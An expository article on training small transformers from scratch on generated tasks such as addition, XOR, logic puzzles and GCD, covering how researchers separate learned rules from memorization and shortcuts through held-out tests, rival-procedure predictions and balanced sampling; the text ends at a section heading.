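# Training transformers from scratch on controlled data to separate rule learning from memorization

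## Why researchers train small transformers from scratch to study rules

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, fitted to a large part of the public internet. Some researchers also train very small transformers. They write a program that generates, say, addition problems, set a network's adjustable numbers to random values, and train it on those problems alone. The trained network has no practical use, but the researchers know every example it was trained on. They can therefore work out whether a correct answer to a new problem came from a general rule, from stored answers, or from a shortcut that happens to work.

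### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program splits the text into units called tokens. In large commercial models, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. For arithmetic, experimenters often make every character its own token, as in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The string 49+07=056 then has nine tokens.

At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given 49+07=05, it should put nearly all of the probability on 6. The output depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it multiplies and adds to turn the input into a prediction. The basic model of Lee and colleagues has about 10.6 million of them. Training starts with these numbers set at random (random initialization), so the first predictions are no better than guesses. An optimization algorithm then works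 through the examples in batches and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At a single position, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero, and an even guess among twelve tokens has a loss of ln 12, or about 2.5.

Training a small transformer from scratch can take little code. In February 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published a single Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs one. The blog post *microgpt demystifying llms* describes it.

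A falling loss is weak evidence that the network is learning a rule. In 49+07=056, the digits before the equals sign could be anything, so only the loss on the answer reflects how well the network has learned addition. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), a study of whether networks can extend arithmetic to the number zero, computes the loss on the answer alone. The loss can also fall because the network learns simpler patterns. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a tiny model trained on strings in which the token right after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, while any token may appear elsewhere. For roughly the first 7,500 training steps, the loss fell as the model learned how common each token is and how to tell the plus sign from the others, but it still broke the rule about 90% of the time, which is chance level. Researchers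 therefore also report accuracy, usually the share of problems for which the entire answer is right.

Before training, researchers divide the examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a held-out set, or test set, which they use only to measure accuracy. Lee and colleagues built their test set by sampling pairs of numbers that do not occur in the training data. Test problems that come from the same sampling procedure as the training problems are in-distribution (ID). Test problems that the experimenter makes different in some chosen way, such as by using longer numbers, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

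The two kinds of score can differ greatly. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5+7 and 7−5 perfectly, but with numbers up to 19 it got none of the additions and only 4.75% of the subtractions right. Single-digit sums give little hint of how to add tens, and a child who had seen only those sums would be stuck too. A low OOD score can therefore reflect what the training data made it possible to learn, as well as how well the model learned it.

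### A table of sums and a column procedure

Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible problems, if 49+07 and 07+49 count separately. A network could get them right in quite different ways.

A network could memorize its training examples and answer from them. For example, if the training data contained 42+57=99, it could reproduce the 99. A network that only memorizes fails when no stored example applies.

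A model could also add in columns, as children do at school. For 47+48, the units give 7+8=15, so it writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens give 4+4+1=9, so the answer is 95. Many problems share sub-steps like 4+4+1=9, which also appears in 46+49 and 45+47. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) counts one such fact for every combination of an upper digit, a lower digit and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200. These 200 facts, plus a way of chaining them, replace a table of 10,000 answers. Column addition is a rule, meaning a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task, seen or unseen.

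The rule therefore needs memorized facts as well. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that nobody can work out 42+57 in columns without knowing 2+7 and 4+5. They call such facts unit rules, and they count a model as following a rule if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. Taken literally, this definition counts a lookup table for two-digit addition as rule-following, because its 10,000 sums are finite and make a small training set. The criterion excludes lookup tables only when the numbers can grow. Three-digit addition has a million problems and ten-digit addition has 10²⁰, while the column procedure still needs only the same 200 facts.

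The kind of facts the network learns matters as much as the number. The network needs only 200 facts if it uses the same ones in every column. It could instead learn one set for the units, where there is never an incoming carry, and another for the tens. It would then hold 300 facts and answer all 10,000 problems correctly, but it would have no facts to apply to a hundreds column.

Between storing answers and calculating them, a network might instead infer 42+57 from the neighbouring problems 42+56=98 and 41+57=98, since sums change smoothly across the table. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, meaning that the network answers a new input from similar training examples and loses the ability if those examples are removed. The term describes how the network's behaviour changes when its training data change, which experimenters can test. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the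 network literally looks anything up in a database.

Case-based reasoning also makes the usual test too easy. If an experimenter withholds a random fifth of the 10,000 sums, a network that has only memorized the other 8,000 will fail on the withheld ones, so the test catches pure memorization. But a withheld sum away from the edge of the table has four immediate neighbours, and the chance that all four are also missing is about 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. Nearly every withheld sum therefore has a close neighbour in the training data. Shintani points out a similar problem with sub-steps, since a simple program that collects them from 80% of the sums and reassembles them gets the other 20% completely right.

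Withholding some problems from training is still the first step, because if the network has trained on every problem, its answers alone can't show whether it memorized them or learned a rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five positions, 2+4 comes out as 1. A lookup table and a network that has learned the cyclic structure can reach the same training loss, and their answers differ only on pairs outside the training set. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports such an experiment on a clock with 113 positions, where 60% of the 12,769 pairs went into training. The network first fitted those pairs by something close to memorization and only later began to answer the withheld pairs correctly, so the conclusion also depends on when the experimenter stops training.

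### What a right answer from a pretrained model leaves open

Testing an existing language model would take far less work than training one from scratch. Such a model is pretrained, meaning its makers first trained it on a large general corpus. Others may then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a narrower task. Outsiders usually know only part of what the corpus contains, so they usually can't tell whether a pretrained model's correct answer came from a learned rule or from memorization.

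Training data may contain test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: web scrapes pick up the test files, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems, fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and developers occasionally add test items on purpose to raise a score. In experiments, researchers have also deliberately added test items to pretraining corpora, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) concludes from these studies that models memorize the added items and use them.

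Close copies are harder to filter out than exact ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model with a public training corpus, for items that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. The search covered all of the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. It found at least one such copy for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies. The search also counted a training item as a copy if it posed a more general version of the task. The MBPP figure therefore partly reflects how common its exercises are, since any large collection of code will include tasks such as flattening a nested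 list.

To test how much the copies matter, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on artificial copies of items from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at the rate of 4 in 10,000 that they estimate for real corpora. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR items that had no copy in the training data. This gain looks like generalization but mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so held-out items from a familiar benchmark can be misleading. For MuSR, the evidence that the gain did not carry over is thin, because the comparison test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it anyway.

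When developers keep the training data secret, outsiders can only look for signs of that data in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of a test item. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signs are often weak in current models.

A model can also answer correctly for the wrong reason when the test questions are not in its corpus. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, study questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France occurs about 211 million times in the corpus they examined and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that picks the more familiar name wrongly answers France. For most pairs, though, this habit gives the right answer, because larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is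 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A high score could therefore reflect how often the names occur rather than knowledge of geography. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that how well a model calculates with numbers similarly correlates with how often those numbers occur in a corpus.

Cleaning the corpus is possible but can remove much of the text. To pretrain a model on English without any arithmetic, Zeng and colleagues rewrote numbers below a million as words and discarded every text that still contained symbols such as + or =. This left 45.1% of the documents, and common date and time formats remained. To check the filtering, they confirmed that this model predicted arithmetic strings much less well than one trained on unfiltered text.

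Unknown pretraining data makes a model's successes harder to interpret than its failures. Hu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 and Llama-2 models on sums. If such a model solves a withheld problem, it may have seen that problem during pretraining. If it fails, the unknown data is a smaller concern, because earlier exposure would more likely have helped than hurt.

### What the experimenter controls and what it costs

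When researchers train a model from scratch, they know what data it has seen. Shintani's training set is all 10,000 two-digit sums, each written as a string of fixed length, and the smallest network in the study has one layer and represents each token with 16 numbers. The experimenter decides how often each problem occurs, how large the numbers get, and which problems to leave out, whether a random handful of sums or every sum that needs a particular sub-step. They can then change one of these choices, train again, and attribute the difference to the change. Researchers can't routinely do this with a model that takes months and a data centre to train.

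Shintani describes the purpose of training small models from scratch as "control rather than scale realism", but the loss of realism matters. Natural text states the same fact in hundreds of wordings, among material on every other subject, and a network trained only on sums has no other skill to draw on. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave the same kinds of task to small transformers trained from scratch and to large pretrained models, and the two behaved differently. They conclude that a theory of language models has to account for data and training as well as the network's design. A failure in a small network therefore does not prove that a large one fails in the same way. Small experiments do sometimes predict the behavior of large models. Chan and colleagues saw their 163-million-parameter models go through a sequence of strategies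 that they then found in pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, the small models learned the comparisons only after the experimenters supplemented natural text with enough artificial sentences that stated the answers.

### Arithmetic, graphs and formal languages

Most of the experiments use tasks from three families, in all of which a program can generate the problems and check the answers.

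In arithmetic a training example looks like 128+367=495, the sample that Lee and colleagues use. Other operations and clock-face addition belong here too.

A graph is a set of points with connections between them. An input might list the arrows A→B, B→C and D→E and then ask whether C can be reached from A. The rule is to follow the arrows from the starting point, and here they lead to C, so the answer is yes. Trees are graphs without loops, and *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) has small networks find paths through them, such as the one to the deepest point. On trees like those in training, nearly all the paths they produced were valid. They did much worse on longer inputs, and worst on trees with a different structure.

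A formal language is an exactly defined set of strings. The best-known example in this literature is the Dyck language of correctly nested brackets. The bracket opened last must close first, so the language contains ([]) but not ([)]. Even simpler tasks use strings of zeros and ones. The parity task is to decide whether the number of ones is odd, as it is in 10110, and the majority task is to decide whether there are more ones than zeros. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned majority and still answered correctly on strings longer than any in training. On parity, the transformers could not fit even the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle is the training process rather than what a transformer can represent.

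## Writing down the rule and its rivals before training

A network can get withheld problems right by using a procedure other than the rule. Before training, the experimenter lists every procedure they can think of that would fit the training examples and writes down what each would answer on the withheld inputs. If two procedures give the same answers on all of these inputs, the network's score can't distinguish between them.

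### Five procedures and their predictions

Most lists start with the same five candidates. The table shows their predictions for two tests. One withholds a random fifth of the two-digit sums, and the other withholds the single input 111 from three-bit XOR (exclusive or, also called parity), where the answer is 1 when the number of ones is odd.

| Procedure | Random fifth of the sums withheld | 111 withheld from XOR (right answer: 1) |
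|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No stored answer | No stored answer |
| Nearest cases | Right for nearly all | 0 |
| Sub-steps seen in training | Right | 1 |
| Statistical shortcut | About as accurate as on the training sums | 0 for the simplest formula, worked out below |
| Full rule | Right | 1 |

The random split detects only the lookup table, while the XOR test also detects reasoning from similar cases. The held-out input 111 has the answer 1. The three training inputs that differ from it in one bit (110, 101 and 011) have the answer 0, the three that differ in two bits (100, 010 and 001) have the answer 1, and 000, which differs in all three, has the answer 0. If a procedure lets every training input vote for its own answer, with weight *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃ for one, two or three differing bits, the right answer gets 3*w*₂ and the wrong one gets 3*w*₁ + *w*₃. The right answer can therefore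 never win as long as closer inputs count at least as much as distant ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) proves this, along with similar results for several standard statistical methods that predict from similarity.

The XOR test does not distinguish learning the full rule from combining steps seen in training. For the input 111, a program that takes the bits two at a time first needs 1⊕1=0 (⊕ stands for XOR) and then 0⊕1=1. The training inputs 110 and 001 already use those steps. To distinguish the two procedures, the experimenter would have to withhold every input that uses a particular step.

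The experimenter also has to guess how large the network's sub-steps are. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on combinations of logical operators that were missing from the training data. The models handled most of them, but standard transformers failed when the missing combination was NOT applied to another operator, even in the simplest sentences. Apparently they had to learn "not (A and B)" and "not (A or B)" as separate facts. An experimenter who had listed NOT as a single reusable sub-step would have wrongly predicted success.

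### Simple formulas as a rival

"Statistical shortcut" is too vague to predict anything until the experimenter names one. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) offers a candidate whose answers can be calculated, the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. Any function of bits can be written as a sum of products of the inputs, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. Abbe and colleagues prove that some simple kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function, and their experiments suggest that certain small transformers tend to do the same.

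For XOR with 111 withheld, the formula *x* + *y* + *z* − 2*xy* − 2*xz* − 2*yz* gives the right answer on all seven training inputs. On 111 it gives 3 − 6 = −3, which is closer to 0 than to 1. The true rule has another term, +4*xyz*, which raises this to 1 but is zero on every training input.

Abbe and colleagues use an example in which a network must learn which side has the majority among three voters, each voting +1 or −1. The training data omits the two ballots in which voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. The lowest-degree formula that fits the training data is (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)/2. On the withheld ballots, it gives −3 when voter 3 votes −1, which has the correct sign, and +1 when voter 3 votes +1, although the majority is −1. Only the second ballot separates the majority rule from this rival, and a network that follows the formula exactly would score 50% on the two ballots,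 which looks like guessing. Comparing the network's answers with each rival's answers, input by input, is therefore more informative than an overall score.

Some transformers behave as this rival predicts. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained a transformer on three of the four inputs of two-bit XOR. In all five runs, each with different random starting weights, it got the three training inputs right and the fourth wrong. The lowest-degree formula that fits the training inputs makes the same error. If 11 is the missing input, that formula is *x* + *y*, which gives 2 instead of 0.

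The preference for low degree doesn't always hold, though. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer trained to output 1 only if all 20 of its input bits were 1. In training, zeros could appear only among the first 15 bits, so the lowest-degree formula ignores the last five and wrongly outputs 1 when the only zeros are there. The transformer got 100% of these new cases right. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, find that the preference can also disappear when the inputs are integers rather than bits. The lowest-degree formula belongs on the list of rivals, but a model that beats it may still be using another shortcut.

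### A logic task that a network solved by counting

Shortcuts can be hard to think of, as *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates. The paper introduced SimpleLogic, a generator for small logic puzzles. A puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("if smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil?"). The correct procedure applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until it reaches the query or nothing new follows. Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model. They first showed that it could do the task by constructing weights with which it solves every puzzle that needs up to ten steps, while the puzzles in the experiment needed at most six.

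The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. One program drew facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. The other fixed which statements were true and then drew rules consistent with them. Either program could produce any puzzle in the class, so the correct procedure was the same for both. BERT reached at least 95.5% accuracy on each program's puzzles at every number of steps. When a model was tested on the other program's puzzles, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 57.3% in one direction and from 99.0% to 69.2% in the other. A model trained on both programs' puzzles still fell to 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly changed version of the second program.

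One cause was the number of rules in a puzzle. With more rules, the query is more likely to be provable. Among the first program's puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true", compared with about half of those with 38 rules. Zhang and colleagues then built a training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. A BERT trained on the original puzzles did worse on the balanced ones, which suggests that it had been using the count. On the second program's six-step puzzles, a BERT trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the one trained on the original puzzles. Most of the gap to perfect accuracy remained, so the count was only part of the explanation.

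Removing shortcuts one at a time also requires generating more and more puzzles. The number of facts and the average length of the rules predict the answer too, and combinations of such features predict it better. For one combination, the researchers estimated that balancing the number of facts alone would require generating 5.5 times as many puzzles as they kept. Adding rule length raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 55.6 times. They conclude that nobody can list every such feature, let alone remove them all.

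Later researchers have instead changed what the model has to output, or how they generate the test. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, reproduced the failure and then trained BART, another pretrained model, to write out the proof. Writing the whole proof at once did not remove the shortcut. A model trained on the second program's puzzles got 93.9% of them right but only 80.6% of the first program's. When the model only had to choose the next rule, and an ordinary program applied it and updated the list of facts, accuracy exceeded 99.8% for every combination of training and test puzzles. Because the program did much of the bookkeeping, this is weaker evidence that a transformer learned the whole procedure. One of the rare remaining errors also reflected the pretraining: the model wrote "courageous" where the rule said "fearless".

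*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) takes the other route, with test puzzles that make counting useless. The puzzles are pairs of logical formulas that differ by a single token, and only one formula in each pair has a solution. Almost any count gives the same result for both, so a model that relies on counts would get about half right. The trained models were almost always right, provided the formulas had as many variables as those in training.

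A model can also fail on new inputs for reasons that have little to do with the rule. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on puzzles like Zhang's, with the reasoning written out, and it failed when tested with variable names that never occurred in training. During training, the vectors for the unused names had drifted together until they were nearly identical, so the network could hardly tell them apart. It did generalize after the researchers made copying from the input easier, trained on many more names, and either froze these vectors or periodically reset them. A list of predictions should therefore include the case where the network has learned the rule but can't distinguish the symbols in the input.

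### Whether the training data determine the answer

In the two-bit XOR experiment of Ma and colleagues, the three training examples are consistent with both XOR and *x* + *y*, so the network's error on the fourth input reflects its inductive bias rather than a failure to learn what the data showed. The same network got the fourth input right in all five runs after the researchers used their knowledge of the rule to add a bias towards the connections between positions that XOR requires.

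Before training, an experimenter should also check whether the training data settle the withheld answer at all. Abbe and colleagues write that "all bets are off" on cases the training data never cover. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) proposes a formal way to check whether a test is possible to pass, and counts as unfair some earlier tests that withheld entire patterns of reasoning. One of them tested models on De Morgan's laws, which relate "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B", without any training on those laws. Usually the data settle the answer only with an added assumption. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a good test as one whose answer follows from the training set "together with an assumption about how knowledge should generalize". The experimenter should list that assumption next to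 the rule.

Gray's experiment withholds one answer from training but leaves enough evidence to deduce it. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once according to a fixed rule. In the main version, a cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule can be written as a table with eight entries, one for each three-cell pattern from 000 to 111. Gray excludes the network's predictions for one of these patterns from the training loss wherever the pattern occurs, at every time step.

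Suppose the missing entry is 111 and part of the first row reads 0 1 1 1 0. The middle three cells have the neighbourhoods 011, 111 and 110, so their values in the next row are 0, unknown and 0. In that row, the middle cell's neighbourhood is 000 if the unknown value is 0, and 010 if it is 1. The table maps these neighbourhoods to 0 and 1 respectively, and the network can learn both entries from other examples. In the training data, the middle cell is 1 in the row after that, so the unknown value must be 1. This deduction assumes that the same table applies at both steps.

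Gray checked the general case with an equation solver. The data never determined the withheld values with one time step but always did with two, where a typical row had about 12.5 unknown values and 31 equations constraining them. The solver is given that the rule is XOR, whereas the network has to learn this.

### What Gray's networks did

The network was a two-layer transformer that read a row of 101 cells and predicted the next four rows. Gray fed its predictions for one row back in as the input for the next, as probabilities rather than rounded zeros and ones. This let an error in the second predicted row adjust the weights that had produced the wrong guess in the first.

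Gray first tested similarity-based methods on the three-bit patterns, and they scored 0% on the withheld entry. Random guessing would score 50%, so the methods were consistently wrong, as the XOR calculation predicts. Gray then gave them the same inputs as the transformer: the whole first row, the position and the time step. A large random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, still scored below 1%, but a nearest-neighbour method reached 36% to 43%.

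Gray trained the transformer ten times with each of the eight entries withheld, and counted a run as a success if it got at least 70% of the withheld cases right. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded. Average accuracy on the withheld cases was 10.6% across all 80 runs, so the 72 unsuccessful runs can't have averaged more than 4%. Those runs nearly always gave the wrong answer instead of guessing, as both similarity and the lowest-degree formula predict.

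All eight successes came from two of the entries. Gray then reran the six entries that had failed completely, training for 220 passes, and 47 of those 60 runs succeeded. Every run succeeded for four of the entries, while 3 and 4 out of 10 succeeded for the other two. In these XOR experiments, accuracy on the withheld entry stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Before that point, its predictions were presumably too noisy for one wrong entry to clearly affect later rows.

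The success rate depends on choices Gray made during the experiment. Gray extended the training after seeing the short runs fail, and did not rerun the two entries that had already partly succeeded. Leaving them out probably did not inflate the success rate, because they had been the easiest, but it means that 47 of 60 does not cover the whole table. The 70% threshold is also lenient for a rule with a single right answer per pattern. Gray's analysis of the networks' internal calculations, which supports the claim that they compute XOR, covers only two runs, both of which scored 100%.

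Gray's evidence that multi-step prediction matters comes from a different rule, which looks at five cells at a time and so has a table of 32 entries. Gray withheld eight of them. With probabilities fed back, all ten runs succeeded, at 96.7% on average. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back, one run in ten succeeded. With a single step of prediction none did, and the average was 63.1%, close to the 62.5% that a constant guess would have scored. One step of data does not determine the missing entries, so the single-step failure is unsurprising. The rounding result is more informative, because the data there do determine the missing entries and the networks mostly failed to recover them. Even with rounding, though, 10 of 60 runs on a third rule recovered an entry that a vote among its three nearest neighbours gets wrong.

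The title's phrase "rules they've never seen" therefore needs qualifying. The networks never saw the output of one table entry, but they trained on its consequences, and the loss penalized errors in those consequences. Language models usually don't train this way. During pretraining, a model receives the true earlier tokens at every position, so a wrong guess at one token does not affect the input for the next. Gray's paper is also a single-author preprint, so an independent replication would be valuable.

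### Chains of operators

Gray's other experiment uses ordinary next-token training and seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR, AND and a shift of the binary digits to the right. Each problem uses two of them without naming them. Applying the first to *a* and *b*, then the second to that result and *c*, gives *d*. The network receives *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*. It has to name the two operations, write out the intermediate result, and apply the second operation to that result and *u*. Gray trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every pair.

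Accuracy on the left-out pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. None of the similarity methods exceeded 18.2%. When the network had to output only the names of the operations, without the intermediate results, accuracy on the four pairs that Gray studied in detail fell from between 28% and 73% to between 6% and 33%. Gray reports each network at the point in training where it did best on an evaluation set, and measures the final score on separate problems. If the evaluation set contained the left-out pair, this choice favours networks that happened to generalize at that moment.

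The list of rivals matters more here than the choice of checkpoint. Each operation in a pair left out of training still occurs in other pairs, and its results appear in the training examples. Gray included a program that builds a table for each operation from those examples and then tries every pair. It solved at least 99% of the problems for each of the seven left-out pairs that Gray lists. Recombining familiar sub-steps therefore predicts success on this test, but the transformers fell well short of it. For a right shift followed by XOR, the program solved 99.8% of the problems and the transformer solved 28.2%.

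## Setting the frequency and range of the training examples

Gray's table-building program can use a sub-step that has occurred in only one training example. A transformer usually needs many examples, so a wrong answer on a withheld problem may only mean that some sub-step was too rare in training. The experimenter writes the program that generates the data, and so controls which operands, lengths and answers occur, how often they occur, and how many times the network trains on the same example.

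### Three ways to draw the operands

The table compares three ways of drawing two numbers below a million.

| Sampling | How the program draws | What it makes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every number is equally likely | Short numbers: 90% of operands have six digits, and about one pair in 100 million has both numbers below 100 |
| Log-uniform | Every number of digits is about equally likely | Pairs of long numbers: 1 pair in 36 has two six-digit numbers, compared with 81% under uniform sampling |
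| Balanced | The program picks a category first, such as the number of carries, and then a problem from it | Typical random problems, and any unusual case that the categories ignore |

Uniform sampling can leave out the problems that distinguish a rule from a shortcut. In 4444444445+5555555555=10000000000, the units column adds up to 10 and produces a carry, and every other column adds up to 9 and so passes the carry on. Two random digits add up to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The probability that a random ten-digit sum has a carry running from the units column through all the others is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁹ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that a million uniform examples include even one such sum is about 1 in 2,200.

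The number of shorter chains also falls quickly with length. A million examples should contain about 3,150 carries that pass through at least three further columns, 22 that pass through at least five, and 2 that pass through at least six. A network that ignored any carry from more than six columns away would get roughly two training examples in a million wrong, and a random test set of 10,000 sums would almost certainly include no such examples.

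Small networks sometimes fail on sums that uniform sampling under-represents, such as those with a carry in every column. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a model that could not reliably solve sums like 445+555=1000. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained models on operands drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, kept the models with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary test sums, and then tested them on under-represented ones. The models stayed generally accurate but did worse as the number of operands rose from two to four.

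### Balancing digits and carries

Lee and colleagues addressed the imbalance in 2023 for sums of numbers with up to three digits. Under uniform sampling, only about one problem in 10,000 has two one-digit operands. Their training set of 10,000 examples instead contained all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 examples for each number of carries from 0 to 3. Accuracy was higher than with random sampling in every category. Random sampling did poorly even on two-digit sums, which would make up only about 100 of its 10,000 examples.

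The carries needed little balancing for numbers this short. By the same column arithmetic, 10,000 uniformly sampled examples would have included about 1,660 with no carry, 3,590 with one, 3,390 with two and 1,360 with three. The distribution of digit lengths changed more drastically. This put all 100 one-digit sums in the training set, so none remain for testing.

Balancing the number of carries still leaves almost no full chains among ten-digit sums. In 9999999999+9999999999 all ten columns produce a carry, but this is easier than a full chain because 9+9 exceeds 9 without a carry from the previous column. About 1 in 500 uniform examples has ten carries, and in nearly all of these at least one column after the units carries by itself. A million examples divided equally among the eleven possible numbers of carries would contain an expected 0.02 full chains. *What Algorithms can Transformers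 Learn?* instead balances the length of the chain, by drawing a length uniformly between zero and the length of the question and then a random problem containing a chain of that length. For ten-digit sums this would put a full chain in about 1 example in 11.

Other papers enrich the data less systematically. After a first model failed on long carries, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) modified 60% of the training examples to make rare cases more common. For long carries, the generator picked one operand and changed some of its digits so that their columns added up to 9. The other 40% stayed random. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) similarly skewed its data for products of two four-digit numbers so that every number of carries from 0 to 7 was well represented.

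Enrichment makes the data less natural and can introduce a new shortcut. If half of the ten-digit examples are full chains and the rest are uniform, a column outside the units place that adds up to 9 receives a carry about 95% of the time, compared with about half the time in purely uniform data. A network could learn to write 0 and pass on a carry whenever a column adds up to 9, without checking for a carry from the right. The experimenter can remove this clue by adding as many sums like 4444444444+5555555555=9999999999, where every column gives 9 and nothing carries, as there are full chains. A uniform test set is still necessary alongside the balanced one, because accuracy on enriched data does not estimate accuracy on random problems.

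### The order in which the network writes the answer

The effect of long carry chains being rare also depends on the format. A network that writes the answer from the left must work out every carry before writing the first digit. If it starts with the units, each digit depends only on two operand digits and one carry. Lee and colleagues reversed the answers, so that 128+367=495 became 128+367=594. With ordinary answers, accuracy on three-digit addition levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the model went from failing to perfect accuracy as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

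*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports the same contrast for long carry chains, which were rare in its training data. Models that wrote the units digit first were nearly perfect at every chain length, while models that wrote the leading digit first fell to 80% accuracy when a carry ran through 20 columns.

Lee and colleagues also tried scratchpads, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. The model needed about 2,000 examples to reach full accuracy when the scratchpad briefly noted each column's digit and carry, and about 1,000 when it explained each step in detail. When the researchers replaced the noted digits and carries with random ones but kept the final answers correct, the model still reached full accuracy, given more examples, so a model may write correct steps without relying on them. They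 also trained models on mixtures of arithmetic and ordinary text. Putting one solved problem before the question raised these models' accuracy a lot, and further solved problems added little.

### Answers have frequencies too

The choice of operands also determines how often each answer occurs, which an experimenter may not notice. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million to find their greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides both. When the pairs are drawn uniformly, the probability that the GCD equals *k* is 6/(π²*k*²), which is about 61% for a GCD of 1 and 6 in 100,000 for a GCD of 100.

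With numbers in base 10, the best of six models answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly. Charton also built a second test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, on which the model got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. It had learned shortcuts based on the last digits, which in base 10 show whether 2, 4, 5 or 25 divides a number. The model answered with the largest number it could test for that divided both operands, so it answered 5 for pairs with a GCD of 15 and 1 for pairs with a GCD of 7. In base 11, the last digit only shows divisibility by 11, and accuracy was 61.8%, about the score from always answering 1.

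Training on log-uniform operands raised the number of GCDs the model predicted correctly in base 10 from 13 to 48, even though the test operands were still uniform and the frequencies of the answers stayed the same. Both operands are below 10 in 3% of the log-uniform examples. Charton suggests that the model memorizes these easy cases and builds on them, much as children learn their tables.

When a GCD of *k* also appeared in the training data with probability proportional to 1/*k*, the number of GCDs the models predicted correctly rose to 65 in base 10 and to 91 in several larger bases. The best models still missed nine GCDs, all of them primes above 53. The models had learned more divisibility tests and were not using Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which doesn't need those tests.

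Making all GCDs equally common in training can make accuracy on random pairs unstable. One base-10 model scored 81% at one evaluation and 6% at the next. Throughout training, it sorted pairs into groups by their last digits and gave one answer for each group. For example, pairs with GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9 belonged to the same group. When operands are sampled uniformly, 1 is by far the most common GCD in that group, so the model answers 1. When all GCDs are equally common, no answer is better than another, and the model's answer drifted from 1 to 19 to 73 within three epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its knowledge of divisibility hardly changed, but its accuracy collapsed when it stopped answering 1, because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1.

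The experimenter therefore needs at least two scores: one on inputs drawn as they naturally occur, and one with equal numbers of each answer.

### Making easy cases more common

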